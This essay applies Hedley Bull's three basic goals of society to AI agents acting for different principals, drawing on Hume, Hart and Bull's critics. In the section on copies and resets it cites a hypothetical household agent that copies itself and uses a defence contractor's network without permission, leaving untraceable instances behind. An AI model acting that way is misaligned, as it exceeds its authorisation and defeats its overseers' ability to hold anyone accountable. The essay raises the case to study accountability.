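# Hedley Bull's three basic rules of society as a test of the norms AI agents need

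## Bull's three rules and the AI agents they might apply to

Hedley Bull (1932–1985) was an Australian scholar of international relations who taught at Oxford. His best-known book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), is about how order is possible among states that have no common government. No police force can compel them, yet most of the time they exchange ambassadors, keep their treaties and leave one another's borders alone.

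Bull argued that every society pursues three basic goals: some security against violence, some assurance that promises will be kept, and some stability in who possesses what. The society of states pursues the same goals through its own rules, without a ruler.

If that claim is true of every society, it might also apply to a society of AI agents, which Bull never considered. Companies now sell these agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision. Agents that work for different people have begun to deal with one another, and no single authority governs all of them. Bull's three goals may therefore be the minimum that such a society would need.

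Bull's general claim about all societies takes up only about three pages of the book, and any extension to software has to rely mostly on those pages. A reviewer for the website E-International Relations finds Bull's original contribution in the first three chapters, on order, and traces most of the later chapters on institutions to the work of Martin Wight, an older theorist. According to *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a chapter in a volume for the book's fortieth anniversary, Hidemi Suganami objects that Bull promises a study of order in world politics and then mostly studies order among states.

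### The three goals

Bull's shorthand for the goals is "life, truth and property". In his own terms, and with the form that each takes among states, they are these:

1. Life. Every society tries to make life "in some measure" secure against violence that ends in death or bodily harm. Among states this goal takes the form of limits on war. States reserve the use of force for themselves and deny it to private groups. They also accept that only some causes justify a war and that there are limits on how to fight one. At the very least, they do not kill one another's envoys.
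2. Truth. Every society tries to ensure that its members keep their promises and carry out their agreements. The version for states is the legal maxim *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept".
3. Property. Every society tries to keep the possession of things stable "to some degree", so that people do not face challenges to it that are "constant and without limit". States recognise one another's property, but Bull thought their mutual recognition of sovereignty more fundamental: each accepts that the others have jurisdiction over their own territory. He pointed out that the idea of sovereignty grew from an older one, that a land and its people belonged to their ruler.

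The qualifiers are part of the claim. A society with violence, broken promises and theft is still a society, as long as they stay within bounds.

Bull presents life, truth and property as goals and rules as the usual means to them, so it slightly overstates his claim to say, as people who cite him often do, that he found three rules every society needs. He thought rules were nearly ubiquitous in human societies, but he deliberately left them out of his definition of order and allowed that order could in principle exist without any. He also didn't offer the list of goals as exhaustive. For the society of states he added goals specific to it: the survival of that society itself, the independence of its members, and peace. Later in the book, he calls the rules that serve the three general goals rules of coexistence, the minimum that lets members of a society live side by side. "The three rules"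 is a convenient name for restraint on force, the keeping of agreements and stability of possession, as long as one remembers that the goals come first.

Shopkeepers depend on a rule against theft partly because they can't make theft impossible, but programmers sometimes can. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever norms it follows, so denying access would serve Bull's third goal without a rule.

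### Order, anarchy, system and society

Bull defined order in social life narrowly, as a pattern of conduct that sustains the basic goals. A row of books on a shelf has order in a broader sense, because it has a pattern. If a librarian arranges the books by author so that readers can find them, the pattern also serves a purpose, as order in social life does. Two families in a blood feud may be perfectly predictable, each killing answering the last, but there is no order between them in Bull's sense because their conduct doesn't sustain the basic goals.

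"Anarchy" means only that there is no common government. In *The English School*, a short introduction to Bull's group of theorists, McGlinchey and Gold (2022) warn that students regularly take the word to mean chaos. Bull agreed with the pessimists in his field that states live in anarchy, but he denied that they therefore live without norms.

Bull also distinguished a system of states from a society of states. States form a system when they have enough contact and enough effect on one another's decisions that each must take the others into account. They form a society when they also recognise some shared interests and values, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and cooperate in running common institutions. In one of Bull's examples, ancient Persia was part of the Greek cities' system but not of their society. The cities had to consider Persia in every serious calculation, as an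 invader or as a possible ally against another city. The Greeks shared a language, games and an oracle, and they recognised rules that limited their wars with one another, but they regarded the Persians as barbarians to whom those rules did not apply.

Dealings alone do not make a society, and Bull said that even agreements may not. European states traded with non-European ones for centuries, exchanged envoys and made treaties about war and peace, but the two sides did not think of themselves as members of one society.

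### Agents, instances, principals and platforms

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or money. Unlike a program that only answers questions, it works in a loop. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. The same software can pause the agent at a checkpoint until a person approves the next step.

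*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement about its personal agents, called Dots, gives an example. A user bought a television a few weeks ago, and the same set is now $300 cheaper. The Dot detects the price drop, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can run at once, even from identical instructions. Reid and colleagues count each one as an agent because it works from its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. A thousand customers of one company may therefore have a thousand agents that all run on the same model. This is one of several ways agents differ from states.

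A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Other parties can't always tell who that is, or that there is an agent at all. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, cites principles that a group of large banks has published for commerce by agents. The first is that everyone in a transaction should know when an AI agent is involved and for whom it is acting. Loosemore runs a website that gives British households their bin collection dates. He also provides two interfaces for software. He asked a friend in the United States to have Muse, Meta's personal agent, find some dates. Muse used the ordinary website, as a human visitor would, and did not declare that it was an agent. This one trial on one site shows that a principal can be invisible to the other side, but not how Muse usually behaves.

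A platform is the service on which agents meet, and its owner can set and enforce rules there. Amazon used that power to block the agent Muse from its site. According to Loosemore, Amazon publicly gave this same lack of transparency as its reason.

How much common government agents live under depends on where they meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- One organisation governs every agent in the system and can change or stop any of them.
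- Several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under rules that all have agreed to.
- Agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority over them.

The open internet is closest to Bull's anarchy. A marketplace with an owner has something more like a local government, and a single firm clearly has one.

### Agents for different people now meet

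In mid-2026 this was still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design. Firms mostly used agents internally, where staff or automatic tests could check the output. Their customer-facing agents had narrow jobs, such as answering queries from a handbook, and strict limits. But consumers' own agents were starting to turn up as "users" of customer-facing services. When such a service runs on an agent, two agents with different principals are dealing with each other.

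That report came out on 10 August, and the consumer side has grown quickly since. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Meta says Muse can book travel, make payments and sell a car, as Revell (2026) reported in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Constantin (2026) adds negotiation in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do, as Bell (2026) reported in October in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Muse reached Australia in November with nine partner businesses, including the ticket seller Ticketek and the property site realestate.com.au, according to Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent*.

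OpenAI launched Dots the same September, at first for individual subscribers who paid $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to those who pay $20 and extended them to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. People still have a role, since American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a wallet inside ChatGPT. But Keverenge (2026) also reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

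These reports mostly cover what the agents can do, what they cost and where people can get them. None counts dealings between agents. Such dealings will probably grow with the number of users, though, because someone who sells a car through an agent needs a buyer, and the buyer may have an agent too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, argued in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a vast economy of agents was on course to arise unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, is a little more cautious about timing, placing complex interactions between different actors' agents in the near future. It also calls for standard agent IDs and a shared terminology, which the field does not yet have.

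### A system, and perhaps a society

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which agents can affect what the others do or know. This is very close to Bull's definition of a system, and judging by the evidence above, agents with different principals are starting to form one. It is much less clear whether they form a society, or could.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) come closest to asking this, in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They propose four conditions for a population of agents to count as a society:

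- Each agent pursues an objective of its own or its user's, even where this conflicts with the aims of others. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that jointly write one program fail this test.
- The agents operate under shared rules, with some way to settle disputes and some consequence for violations.
- The agents themselves make the decisions. Trading programs that rigidly execute a firm's strategy make up, at most, a society of firms.
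- The population is large, and its members keep interacting over time.

Lee and colleagues say that no existing population fully meets all four conditions. Agents that work across the open internet for their users, and deal with one another through improvised channels, fail the second. Bull would probably have agreed, but for a different reason. Lee and colleagues look for rules that a platform or system imposes on the agents, whereas Bull asked whether the members regard themselves as bound by the rules. It is an open question whether an AI agent can regard itself as bound by anything, or whether only its principal can.

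Their paper draws on social contract theory and institutional economics, and does not try to specify which rules a society of agents must have. No published work seems to apply Bull's three goals to AI agents, though an earlier version of the idea could well exist, since computer scientists were writing about norms for multi-agent systems long before language models. Bull defined social order as a pattern of human activity, and he based the three goals on facts about human beings, such as their vulnerability to violence. Applying the goals to programs is therefore an inference, and it could fail in two ways. Restraint on force might matter little among agents that have no bodies to injure, or agents might keep all three rules and still need another norm that human societies could take for granted. Would the minimum for a population of agents that act for different people be exactly these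 three rules: restraint on force, the keeping of agreements and stability of possession?

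## Why Bull thought every society needs these rules

A population of AI agents would need Bull's three rules only if the reasons human societies need them also applied to agents. Bull gave his reasons in a few sentences, calling the three goals elementary, primary and universal. Each of these is a different kind of claim and needs a different kind of evidence.

### Elementary, primary and universal

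Bull called these rules "elementary", meaning that we would hardly call a group a society if its members did not expect to be safe from one another, to see promises kept or to have stable possession of their things. This is partly a claim about how people use the word "society", which could be tested by asking whether an anthropologist who came across such a group would call it one. Bull presumably also thought that groups with these expectations live differently from groups without them, which is a claim about the world. But a definition can't show what a group needs. A thousand programs that dealt with one another without any such expectations might still get their work done, even if we refused to call them a society.

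Bull called these goals "primary", meaning that a society's other goals presuppose them. This is a causal claim, and he gave a different mechanism for each goal. People who constantly fear death or injury can't spare enough energy and attention to accomplish anything else. People who can't assume that others will keep agreements have no reason to make any, so they can't cooperate. Bull was more cautious about possession. He found it difficult to imagine stable social relations if nobody could count on keeping anything, given what human beings are like and that there is not enough of what they want.

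His claim about agreements looks too strong. Two strangers can swap a knife for a blanket on the spot without trusting each other, so some cooperation survives without promises, but any exchange in which one side has to go first disappears. Testing a causal claim like this would mean weakening one expectation, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether trade, schooling and worship declined. Such a test is rarely possible with historical cases, since a war or a famine tends to weaken all three expectations at once, but it is at least possible with software agents.

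Bull called the goals "universal", meaning that all actual societies appear to take account of them. A survey of known societies could support this claim, and one clear exception would refute it, but Bull did not carry out a survey. Hall (2012) writes in *Taming the Anarchical Society* that Bull asserts the universal goals, and finds the argument of Bull's whole book thin. Hall partly blames Bull's training. Most of the older theorists in Bull's circle were historians, but Bull's first degree was in philosophy, and he preferred to think a subject through.

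Calling the goals elementary can also make it impossible to test whether they are universal. If an explorer reported a people who never expected anyone to keep a promise, Bull could answer that they were not a society, and he could dismiss any other exception the same way. To avoid this, one has to first identify societies in some other way, say as populations whose members have dealt with one another for several generations, and only then look for the three goals. One also has to decide which groups to include, since a group like a chess club has no rule of its own against murder because the law of the country already supplies one.

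Bull's causal claim is useful for studying a population unlike any on record. Even if every human society has pursued the three goals, the reason might be something particular to humans. The causal claim depends on whether a population's members can harm one another, depend on one another, and want things that are in short supply, and one can check each of these in a new population.

Bull limited his claim to what societies need. He did not say that order should always come before other goals, such as justice, or argue, as natural-law thinkers had, that reason shows the three goals to be binding on everyone. The claim is still unusually general for him. According to *Bull's Political Vision*, most of his claims about order in world politics were judgements about his own time, which later readers are free to revise.

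### The facts behind each rule

Bull largely borrowed his account of those facts. In a note to the book's first chapter, *The Concept of Order in World Politics* (1977), he wrote that his analysis had many sources, and he singled out the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In the chapter itself, he also credited the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume.

Hart was a legal positivist, which means that he thought a rule could be valid law and still be immoral. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he nevertheless granted that the natural-law tradition had a core of good sense. Given some obvious facts about human beings, and given that most of them want to go on living, people would have no reason to obey a legal or moral system voluntarily unless it contained certain rules. He called these rules the "minimum content of natural law". Skubik, in *The Minimum Content of Natural Law*, sets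 out the five facts, which Hart called truisms, with the rules that each one supports:

- People are vulnerable to bodily attack, so they need rules that restrict violence.
- They are approximately equal. Nobody is strong or clever enough to dominate all the others, so everyone has a reason to accept a system of mutual forbearance and compromise.
- Their altruism is limited. Angels would not need rules against aggression, and devils who wanted to destroy others at any cost to themselves could not keep them.
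- Resources are limited, and people have to grow, win or make what they need. This calls for some form of property, and for promises, so that people can divide up the work.
- Their understanding and strength of will are limited. Most people can see why the rules benefit them, but some will give in to temptation, so there have to be sanctions to protect those who obey from those who don't.

Bull's shorter version derives restraint on force from people's vulnerability to violence and their tendency to use it. It derives the keeping of agreements from people's dependence on one another for material needs, and stability of possession from limited altruism and limited abundance. It omits approximate equality and weakness of will, which suits his subject, since states are very unequal and have no government above them to punish the weak-willed ones.

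Hart also assumed that the people concerned want to survive. He thought he could, because he was discussing arrangements for continued existence, not "those of a suicide club". This assumption is hardly controversial for humans, but without some such aim, people's vulnerability gives them no reason to want a rule against violence.

Hume's three rules in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) differ from Bull's. They cover stability of possession, the transfer of possessions by consent, and the performance of promises, but not violence against the body. Hume explained that a thief can keep the coat he takes from you, while an attacker who injures your arm can't acquire it for himself. He concluded that people most needed to protect their possessions from one another.

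Transfer by consent solves a problem that stable possession creates. In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume admitted that rules such as inheritance and first occupation depend largely on chance, so things often end up with people who have no use for them. Yet if people could seize whatever suited them better, possession would become unstable again. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains that the remedy had to lie between rigid stability and letting people take what they liked. Hume's answer was that people keep their possessions unless they agree to part with them.

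Hume illustrated the need for promises with the example of two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today, the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs help with the harvest. The second farmer would benefit from helping today if he could rely on the first to help him tomorrow. If he can't, he stays at home, his neighbour does the same the next day, and both lose corn. A promise from the first farmer lets the second rely on him, provided that people generally keep promises.

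Bull therefore combined ideas from two sources, taking security against violence from the line of thought that runs from Thomas Hobbes to Hart, and promises and stable possession from Hume. He did not list Hume's rule about transfer by consent separately. Hume had applied his rules to states, though he thought they bound princes less strictly than private people. He wrote that without stable possession there would be perpetual war among nations, without transfer by consent there would be no commerce, and without promises there would be no alliances.

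### A need that depends on conditions

In *Of Justice*, Hume asked readers to imagine that nature supplied everyone with everything they could want, without work or uncertainty. Nobody would bother to divide goods into mine and yours, because anyone who lost something could reach for another. He thought the same would happen if people cared about others' interests as much as their own. On his view, rules of property are useful only when people are somewhat selfish and goods are somewhat scarce.

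Bull repeated Hume's argument that rules of property would be impossible to maintain if people were wholly egotistical about material things, or if the things they wanted were totally scarce. By the same argument, the rules would be unnecessary if people were wholly altruistic, or if there were total abundance. Hart made a similar point about violence. If humans had shells that made them practically immune to attack by each other, as some animals do, one obvious reason for the commandment not to kill would vanish.

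Skubik thinks Hume and Hart drew these conditions too narrowly, and quotes a reply to Hart by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas imagines tortoises whose shells make them impossible to kill or hurt. A group of them could still imprison another tortoise by standing in a ring around it, or undo whatever it did. Anyone who wants to accomplish something in a world shared with others is vulnerable in this way. On this view, the relevant condition is that members have interests others can damage, whether or not they have bodies that others can injure.

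People would still have reasons to want rules if goods were abundant and everyone were altruistic. A man who takes a piece of driftwood from an endless supply and carves it into a flute has an interest in that particular piece that another piece would not satisfy. Altruistic people still misjudge things and harm one another by accident, so they would want some rules about care and compensation.

This seems right, but it makes the condition less informative. Vulnerability to bodily harm is a narrow condition that supports a definite rule. Almost anything with aims in a shared world has vulnerable interests, so the wider condition nearly always holds, and it doesn't determine which kinds of damage a rule should forbid. A rival shop damages my interests by selling better bread, for example, but few people think a society needs a rule against that.

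Extreme scarcity is harder to study, and most of the evidence comes from shipwrecks. Skubik compares two. In 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, and four men drifted for weeks in a lifeboat with almost no food or water. Two of them agreed to kill the cabin boy, who was already close to death, and the three survivors ate him. The English court rejected necessity as a defence and convicted the two men of murder, though the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison. In the other case, an American ship hit an iceberg and the crew of its overloaded longboat threw fourteen passengers into the sea. The American judge told the jury that the criminal law does not apply in some cases of real necessity, because law exists for the ordinary demands of life.

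The American judge was close to Hume's view, and the English court was not. The sailors' conduct is more informative than either ruling. The captain of the *Mignonette* had suggested drawing lots, and the mate of the longboat ordered his men to spare women and not to separate husbands from wives. Skubik points out that such people bring their ideas of fairness with them from the society they have left. The cases show that some rules can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a few weeks, but they can't show whether people who had known only extreme scarcity would develop rules at all.

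### Whose interests the rules serve

Marxists object that social rules serve the ruling class. Where a few families own all the land, a rule against taking other people's property mostly protects those families, and saying that "society" needs the rule hides this.

Bull accepted most of the objection. He wrote that the dominant members of a society shape which kinds of violence its rules restrict, which agreements they enforce and which property rights they recognise. But he denied that this explains why the rules exist at all. He thought everyone has an interest in some limits on violence, some expectation that people will keep agreements and some rules of property. Even those who want to overthrow the existing order want rules that favour them, not a society without such rules.

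The history of revolutions mostly supports Bull. The Soviet government abolished private ownership of land, but in 1932 it made the theft of collective-farm property punishable by death. A Marxist who expects communism to bring abundance could add, following Hume, that property rules will eventually have no point. That would not contradict Bull, because he had already made the need for these rules conditional on scarcity.

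The reply is weaker than it looks, however, because people live under a particular rule of property, not just "some rule of property". A slave whose owner holds her under property law might be better off with no such law, even if a fair one would be better still. Bull's argument can show that a population needs some rule, but it can't justify the rule that the population has or show that every member gains from it.

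### Whether the list is arbitrary

Another objection is that Bull mistook the concerns of modern Western states for the needs of every society. Schouenborg (2011), in *A New Institutionalism?*, raises it while looking for categories that would fit international societies in any period of history. Barry Buzan, a later theorist of the English School, had built such a scheme by taking over Bull's three goals and adding two more categories, membership and authoritative communication. Schouenborg doubts that the original three are as timeless as they appear:

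- For long stretches of history people considered war entirely legitimate. Ancient Greek observers, for instance, showed little sign of rejecting war as such.
- Earlier societies had possessions, but seldom treated property as an inalienable right of the individual, which is a Western and especially an English-speaking idea.
- The emphasis on agreements reflects the central place of international law in the European order of sovereign states.

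These points count more against Buzan's scheme than against Bull's claim about societies in general. Bull required only that life be secure "in some measure", and the same Greek observers regarded civil war, in which members of one city killed each other, as a very serious problem. Bull also said that it made no difference whether possession was private or communal. And people kept promises long before there was any international law. Schouenborg does not call the three categories wrong either. Buzan's additions may be more of a problem for Bull, because they suggest that his list is too short. It is hard to see how a population could keep any of the three rules if its members could not communicate or did not know who counted as a member.

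Schouenborg also accuses Bull of functionalism, which means explaining institutions by what they do for society. Bull had denied this, but Schouenborg finds the denial unconvincing because Bull argued that institutions such as diplomacy and international law sustain the three goals. Functional explanations easily become circular, as when someone argues that property exists because society needs it, then cites its existence as proof of the need.

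Basu Mellish (2023), in *Returning to Hedley Bull*, defends a version of Bull's method and proposes that an institution is basic if ordered relations among states would be impossible without it. *An English School Analysis of Colonialism, Decolonization* (Basu Mellish, 2026), a doctoral thesis, develops this proposal and answers the charge of functionalism by distinguishing what an international society requires from which institutions a given society has. Different institutions can meet the same requirement. European states recognised one another as equals, while China's neighbours in East Asia recognised China as their superior, and both arrangements settled who ruled where. The distinction removes the circularity, because a population can need a rule and never develop it.

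Two theorists can both start from what a society needs, however, and still disagree about what those needs are. Basu Mellish applies the test and arrives at four functions that differ from Bull's list. An international society needs ways for its members to recognise one another as legitimate, to communicate and reach agreements, to exchange things, and to manage the great powers. Both lists include agreements, and recognition serves part of the purpose that Bull gave to sovereignty, but Basu Mellish does not list restraint on force as a separate function.

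Basu Mellish anticipates the complaint that the four functions are just another list, and answers partly that they can accommodate almost every institution earlier theorists named. That shows agreement among scholars rather than necessity. The thesis offers a better test when it discusses the balance of power, which Bull and others had thought basic. Basu Mellish leaves it out, partly because the international society centred on China lasted without one. The right way to show that something is unnecessary is to find a society that endures without it. Neither Schouenborg nor Basu Mellish identifies a society that endured without any restraint on force, any keeping of agreements or any stability of possession. But both write about relations between states or other political communities, so neither has really looked for one among societies of individuals.

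### Four questions for any population

Bull's argument is strongest as a set of claims that, if certain facts hold, a population without a certain rule will have trouble achieving much else. In that form, we can apply it to any population by asking four questions about each rule.

1. Does the condition behind the rule hold? Hume's imaginary world of plenty has no use for property because the condition fails.
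2. What counts as a breach? The tortoises show that the answer may be unfamiliar, and the Marxist objection shows that somebody will benefit from how it is drawn.
3. What fails if nobody expects others to keep the rule? The question concerns expectations because a society can survive many thefts as long as people generally count on keeping their things.
4. Could design do the rule's work? Bull mentioned conditioning as a possible substitute for rules, and a locked door protects property even from people who have never heard of a rule against theft.

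On a long voyage in a sailing ship whose stores of food, drink and clothing never run out, the condition behind the rule of possession fails for most of what the sailors use. Taking another man's biscuit is rude at worst, and nothing would go wrong if nobody expected to keep his own. But there is only one dry bunk beside the stove and one copy of each letter from home, so the condition does hold for these. A sailor who couldn't count on keeping his letters would carry them inside his shirt. Design can help, since a sea chest with a lock protects the letters. Giving everyone a dry bunk would take more carpentry, and until that is done the crew need a rule about who sleeps beside the stove.

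Even with endless stores, the crew would need a rule restraining force, because sailors could still injure one another and quarrel over insults, rank or cards. Hitting a man would clearly break this rule, and so would shutting him in the hold. If nobody expected restraint, no one would dare to sleep while the others were awake, or climb the mast with an enemy holding the rope. The captain could lock up the knives, but that wouldn't replace the rule, because the crew need knives for their work and a man can also kill with a rope.

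Even a well-stocked ship needs somebody to steer through the night, and each man on watch relies on another to relieve him at four in the morning. If that man stays in bed, he breaks his promise. If he turns up drunk, he probably breaks it too, although the crew may have to argue about it. If nobody expected relief to come, few would agree to take the first watch. A bell could wake the next man but couldn't make him get up. If a device held the ship on course by itself, the crew would have much less to promise each other.

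## How AI agents differ from sovereign states

Bull distrusted arguments that draw conclusions about states from how individual people behave. According to the best-known one, people without a government live in fear of one another, so states, which have no government above them, must live in the same fear until they submit to a world government. Bull called this the domestic analogy and thought its proponents overlooked how little states resemble people. An argument from states to AI agents could go wrong in the same way.

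Even Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher most associated with the analogy, did not suggest that kings should submit to a common ruler, though he compared them to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed at one another. Bull noted this in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981) and thought Hobbes's position might be consistent. People submit to a sovereign partly to form a group strong enough to resist outsiders, and mankind as a whole has no outsiders to resist.

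### What makes anarchy bearable for states

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull explained that states can bear anarchy better than individuals could, partly because a state is hard to destroy with a single blow. He quoted the philosopher Spinoza, who observed that a commonwealth can guard itself against the sleep, illness and old age that a man is subject to. Wars between states also took time, at least before nuclear weapons, and a state that lost one army could often raise another.

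A running instance of a model is more fragile than any human, since whoever controls the computer can end it with one command. The model itself may be harder to destroy than any state, because anyone with a copy of its file can start it again. States mostly face threats from other states, but the parties best placed to end an agent are its own principal, the company that runs its model, and the platform it works on.

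States are also unequally vulnerable. Hobbes thought the weakest man could kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, so everybody had the same reason to want a sovereign. Luxembourg poses no such threat to the United States. Bull thought this inequality helped to keep order, because great powers don't need to fear everyone and can settle some matters among themselves. Agents are more like individuals in ability, and perhaps even more equal, because a student's agent and a bank's agent may run on the same model. But they are more like states in resources, because the bank can pay for more computing power, better data and lawyers.

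Finally, states protect ordinary life. Hobbes argued that people without a government can't farm or trade because they spend all their strength on defence. He noticed that quarrels between kings don't have this effect, since each king protects the work of his subjects. An agent has no subjects whose work can continue while it defends itself. It has less time and computing power for its task when it has to check the other side, so here it resembles Hobbes's people without a government. Its principal does have a fallback. If dealings between shopping agents collapsed into fraud, customers could go back to shopping for themselves, though a firm that had dismissed its purchasing department would find this harder.

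Agents therefore lack most of what makes anarchy bearable for states. States get by with Bull's three rules and no government above them, but this is only weak evidence that agents could do the same.

### Copies and resets

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose agent offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a cluster of small, cheap agents that examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and it is hard to say even how many agents took part. One instance appears in the logs as having authorised the connection, but nobody admits to having run it.

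An AI agent can split in two in a moment, without anyone outside knowing. States also split and merge, but rarely and publicly. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, governments spent years settling which successor states would take over its debts and nuclear weapons.

Bull's rules all assume that the members of a society persist. Destroying an agent matters less if its owner can restore it from a saved copy, and a promise is less reliable if the agent that made it can vanish and return under a new name. Copying also complicates possession. When a country splits, each piece of land ends up on one side of the new border, but when an agent that holds the password to an account copies itself, both copies can spend the money in it.

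Resetting an agent can also erase its record of agreements. If a firm restores yesterday's version of its agent after a crash, the agent has no record of what it agreed to this morning. States keep archives so that their records survive changes of staff. Owners of agents can do the same by storing the record of agreements outside the agent.

### Instances that make the same choice

Two instances of one model with the same information will often do the same thing. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a one per cent chance of breaking a rule on any given day. If their failures are independent, about ten agents break it each day, and a marketplace can hire enough staff to handle them. If all thousand run on one model and the same situation makes them all fail, the average is still ten a day, but the marketplace goes about three months without a breach and then has a thousand in one day, too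 many for the same staff to handle.

Bull allowed for some violence and theft in any society, and he presumably imagined a few people breaking rules that most others kept. With AI agents, many may break a rule at the same time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes something similar in a hypothetical electricity market, where trading agents follow one another and prices swing. Correlated behavior can also help. If a model reliably keeps agreements, so do its thousands of instances, whereas there has never been a way to make many states keep their agreements at once.

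### Principals, training and speed

A state acts for its people, at least in theory, but no outside party owns it. An agent has a principal who gives it a task and can stop it. Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no software agent yet set its own goals without an overall goal from its developers. In this respect an agent is less like a state than like an ambassador, who negotiates for a government until it recalls him.

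Having an owner helps with all three rules, because a court that can't punish a program can fine its owner. Arbel and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. The owner may be bankrupt, dead or abroad. More importantly, an owner who took reasonable care may have had no way to foresee what the agent would do. They compare this to a legal system that can punish only Walmart when a Walmart employee commits murder. The comparison is a little unfair, since employees have private lives and grudges, while an agent runs only because somebody started it. But people delegate work so that they don't have to review every decision, and some of those decisions will be bad.

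Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an agent or its user made a decision. Lee and colleagues found that public posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, did not show how far the agents were acting on their own and how far their users were prompting them. A state's neighbours have a similar difficulty when a general exceeds his orders, but they can usually ask his government.

Training has no real equivalent among states. Developers reward a model for good outputs, penalise it for bad ones, and hope that it generalises correctly. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy may conclude that it can urinate in the bedroom instead. Likewise, training that stops an agent from taking people's money may not stop it from taking computing time that another agent has reserved. Training can also spread a norm very quickly. States took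 centuries to settle how to treat one another's envoys, whereas a developer could put a comparable rule into millions of agents with one update and accidentally remove it with the next.

The world had about 150 states when Bull wrote, few enough for a large foreign ministry to follow most of the others, whereas Arbel and colleagues expect millions of agents that take billions of actions. When a state breaks a rule, other states protest, negotiate or impose sanctions, which takes days or months. In that time a fast agent could repeat the breach thousands of times. This speed makes prevention more valuable relative to deterrence, especially for the rules on force and possession, where the harm may be complete before anyone complains. Speed matters less for a promise to deliver something next month.

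### Who counts as a member

Rules about conduct need a prior rule about whose conduct they govern. Bull called this the constitutional normative principle of world politics, or more simply, the membership principle. In the modern world, it makes states, rather than individuals or churches, the members of international society, with rights and duties. Bull pointed out that people could organise the world on other principles, such as a universal empire or a single community of all human beings.

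Philosophers have recently proposed many ways to draw the boundary around an AI. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six from earlier work: the weights (the numbers that training produces), an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a model together with the software and setting around it. Much of this literature is about where an AI's mind or self might be. Members of a society have a more practical need to know who made a promise, who holds an asset and who would bear a penalty.

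Take two rival furniture makers, Hale and Moran, whose purchasing agents run on the same model. On Monday Hale's agent agrees to sell Moran's agent some surplus oak, for delivery on Friday. On Thursday the price jumps, and Hale's agent sells the oak to somebody else. Who broke the promise depends on the membership principle:

- If the members are instances, perhaps nobody did. The instance that promised the oak ended on Monday night, and the instance that sold it on Thursday had promised nothing.
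- If the member is the model, it made a promise to itself and broke it. Withdrawing the model as a penalty would hurt Moran as much as Hale. It is also hard to treat instances as one party when they disagree. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that simultaneous instances with the same persona, or character, can hold contradictory beliefs, and these two may well disagree about what the oak is worth.
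- If the members are deployed agents, Hale's agent broke the promise. A deployed agent is the lasting arrangement of model, instructions, memory and accounts that Hale set up, whichever instance happens to be running. Moran can complain to the marketplace, which can suspend the agent's account.
- If the members are principals, Hale broke a contract and Moran can sue. Most courts would probably see it this way. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and it doesn't by itself change how the agent behaves next week.

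The deployed agent is the closest of these to a state. France has been a kingdom, an empire and several republics since 1789, but its neighbours have generally continued to treat it as France. A deployed agent can likewise remain the same party after its owner moves it to a new model. Beckmann and Butlin defend a view of AI minds on which changing the model ends the old instance, even if the user's conversation continues. They may be right about minds, but a contract can still treat the agent as the same party.

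Hale's and Moran's agents are less separate than two employees would be, because they share a model. Moran's agent can estimate the lowest price that Hale's agent would accept by working out what it would accept in that agent's position, and the shared model may make the estimate very good. No state has ever been able to read a rival's intentions so easily.

Holding only the deployed agent responsible wouldn't work, because its owner can abandon it and set up another. A workable principle probably needs both a registered agent and a principal who answers for it. Arbel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They call linking an AI's action to a human "thin" identity, and sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals "thick" identity. To provide both, they propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts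 and face lawsuits. It could act only by presenting a digital certificate, so courts wouldn't have to work out which AI instance took each action.

Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers of such a corporation to guard the certificate, since a subordinate with different goals could waste the corporation's money. Corporations that did this badly would go broke, and the survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals. This is plausible, but badly run corporations could do a good deal of harm before going bankrupt. Owners would also have a motive to stay out of the scheme, because anyone who uses AIs risks liability and would prefer the AIs' actions to be hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law would have to require owners to take part.

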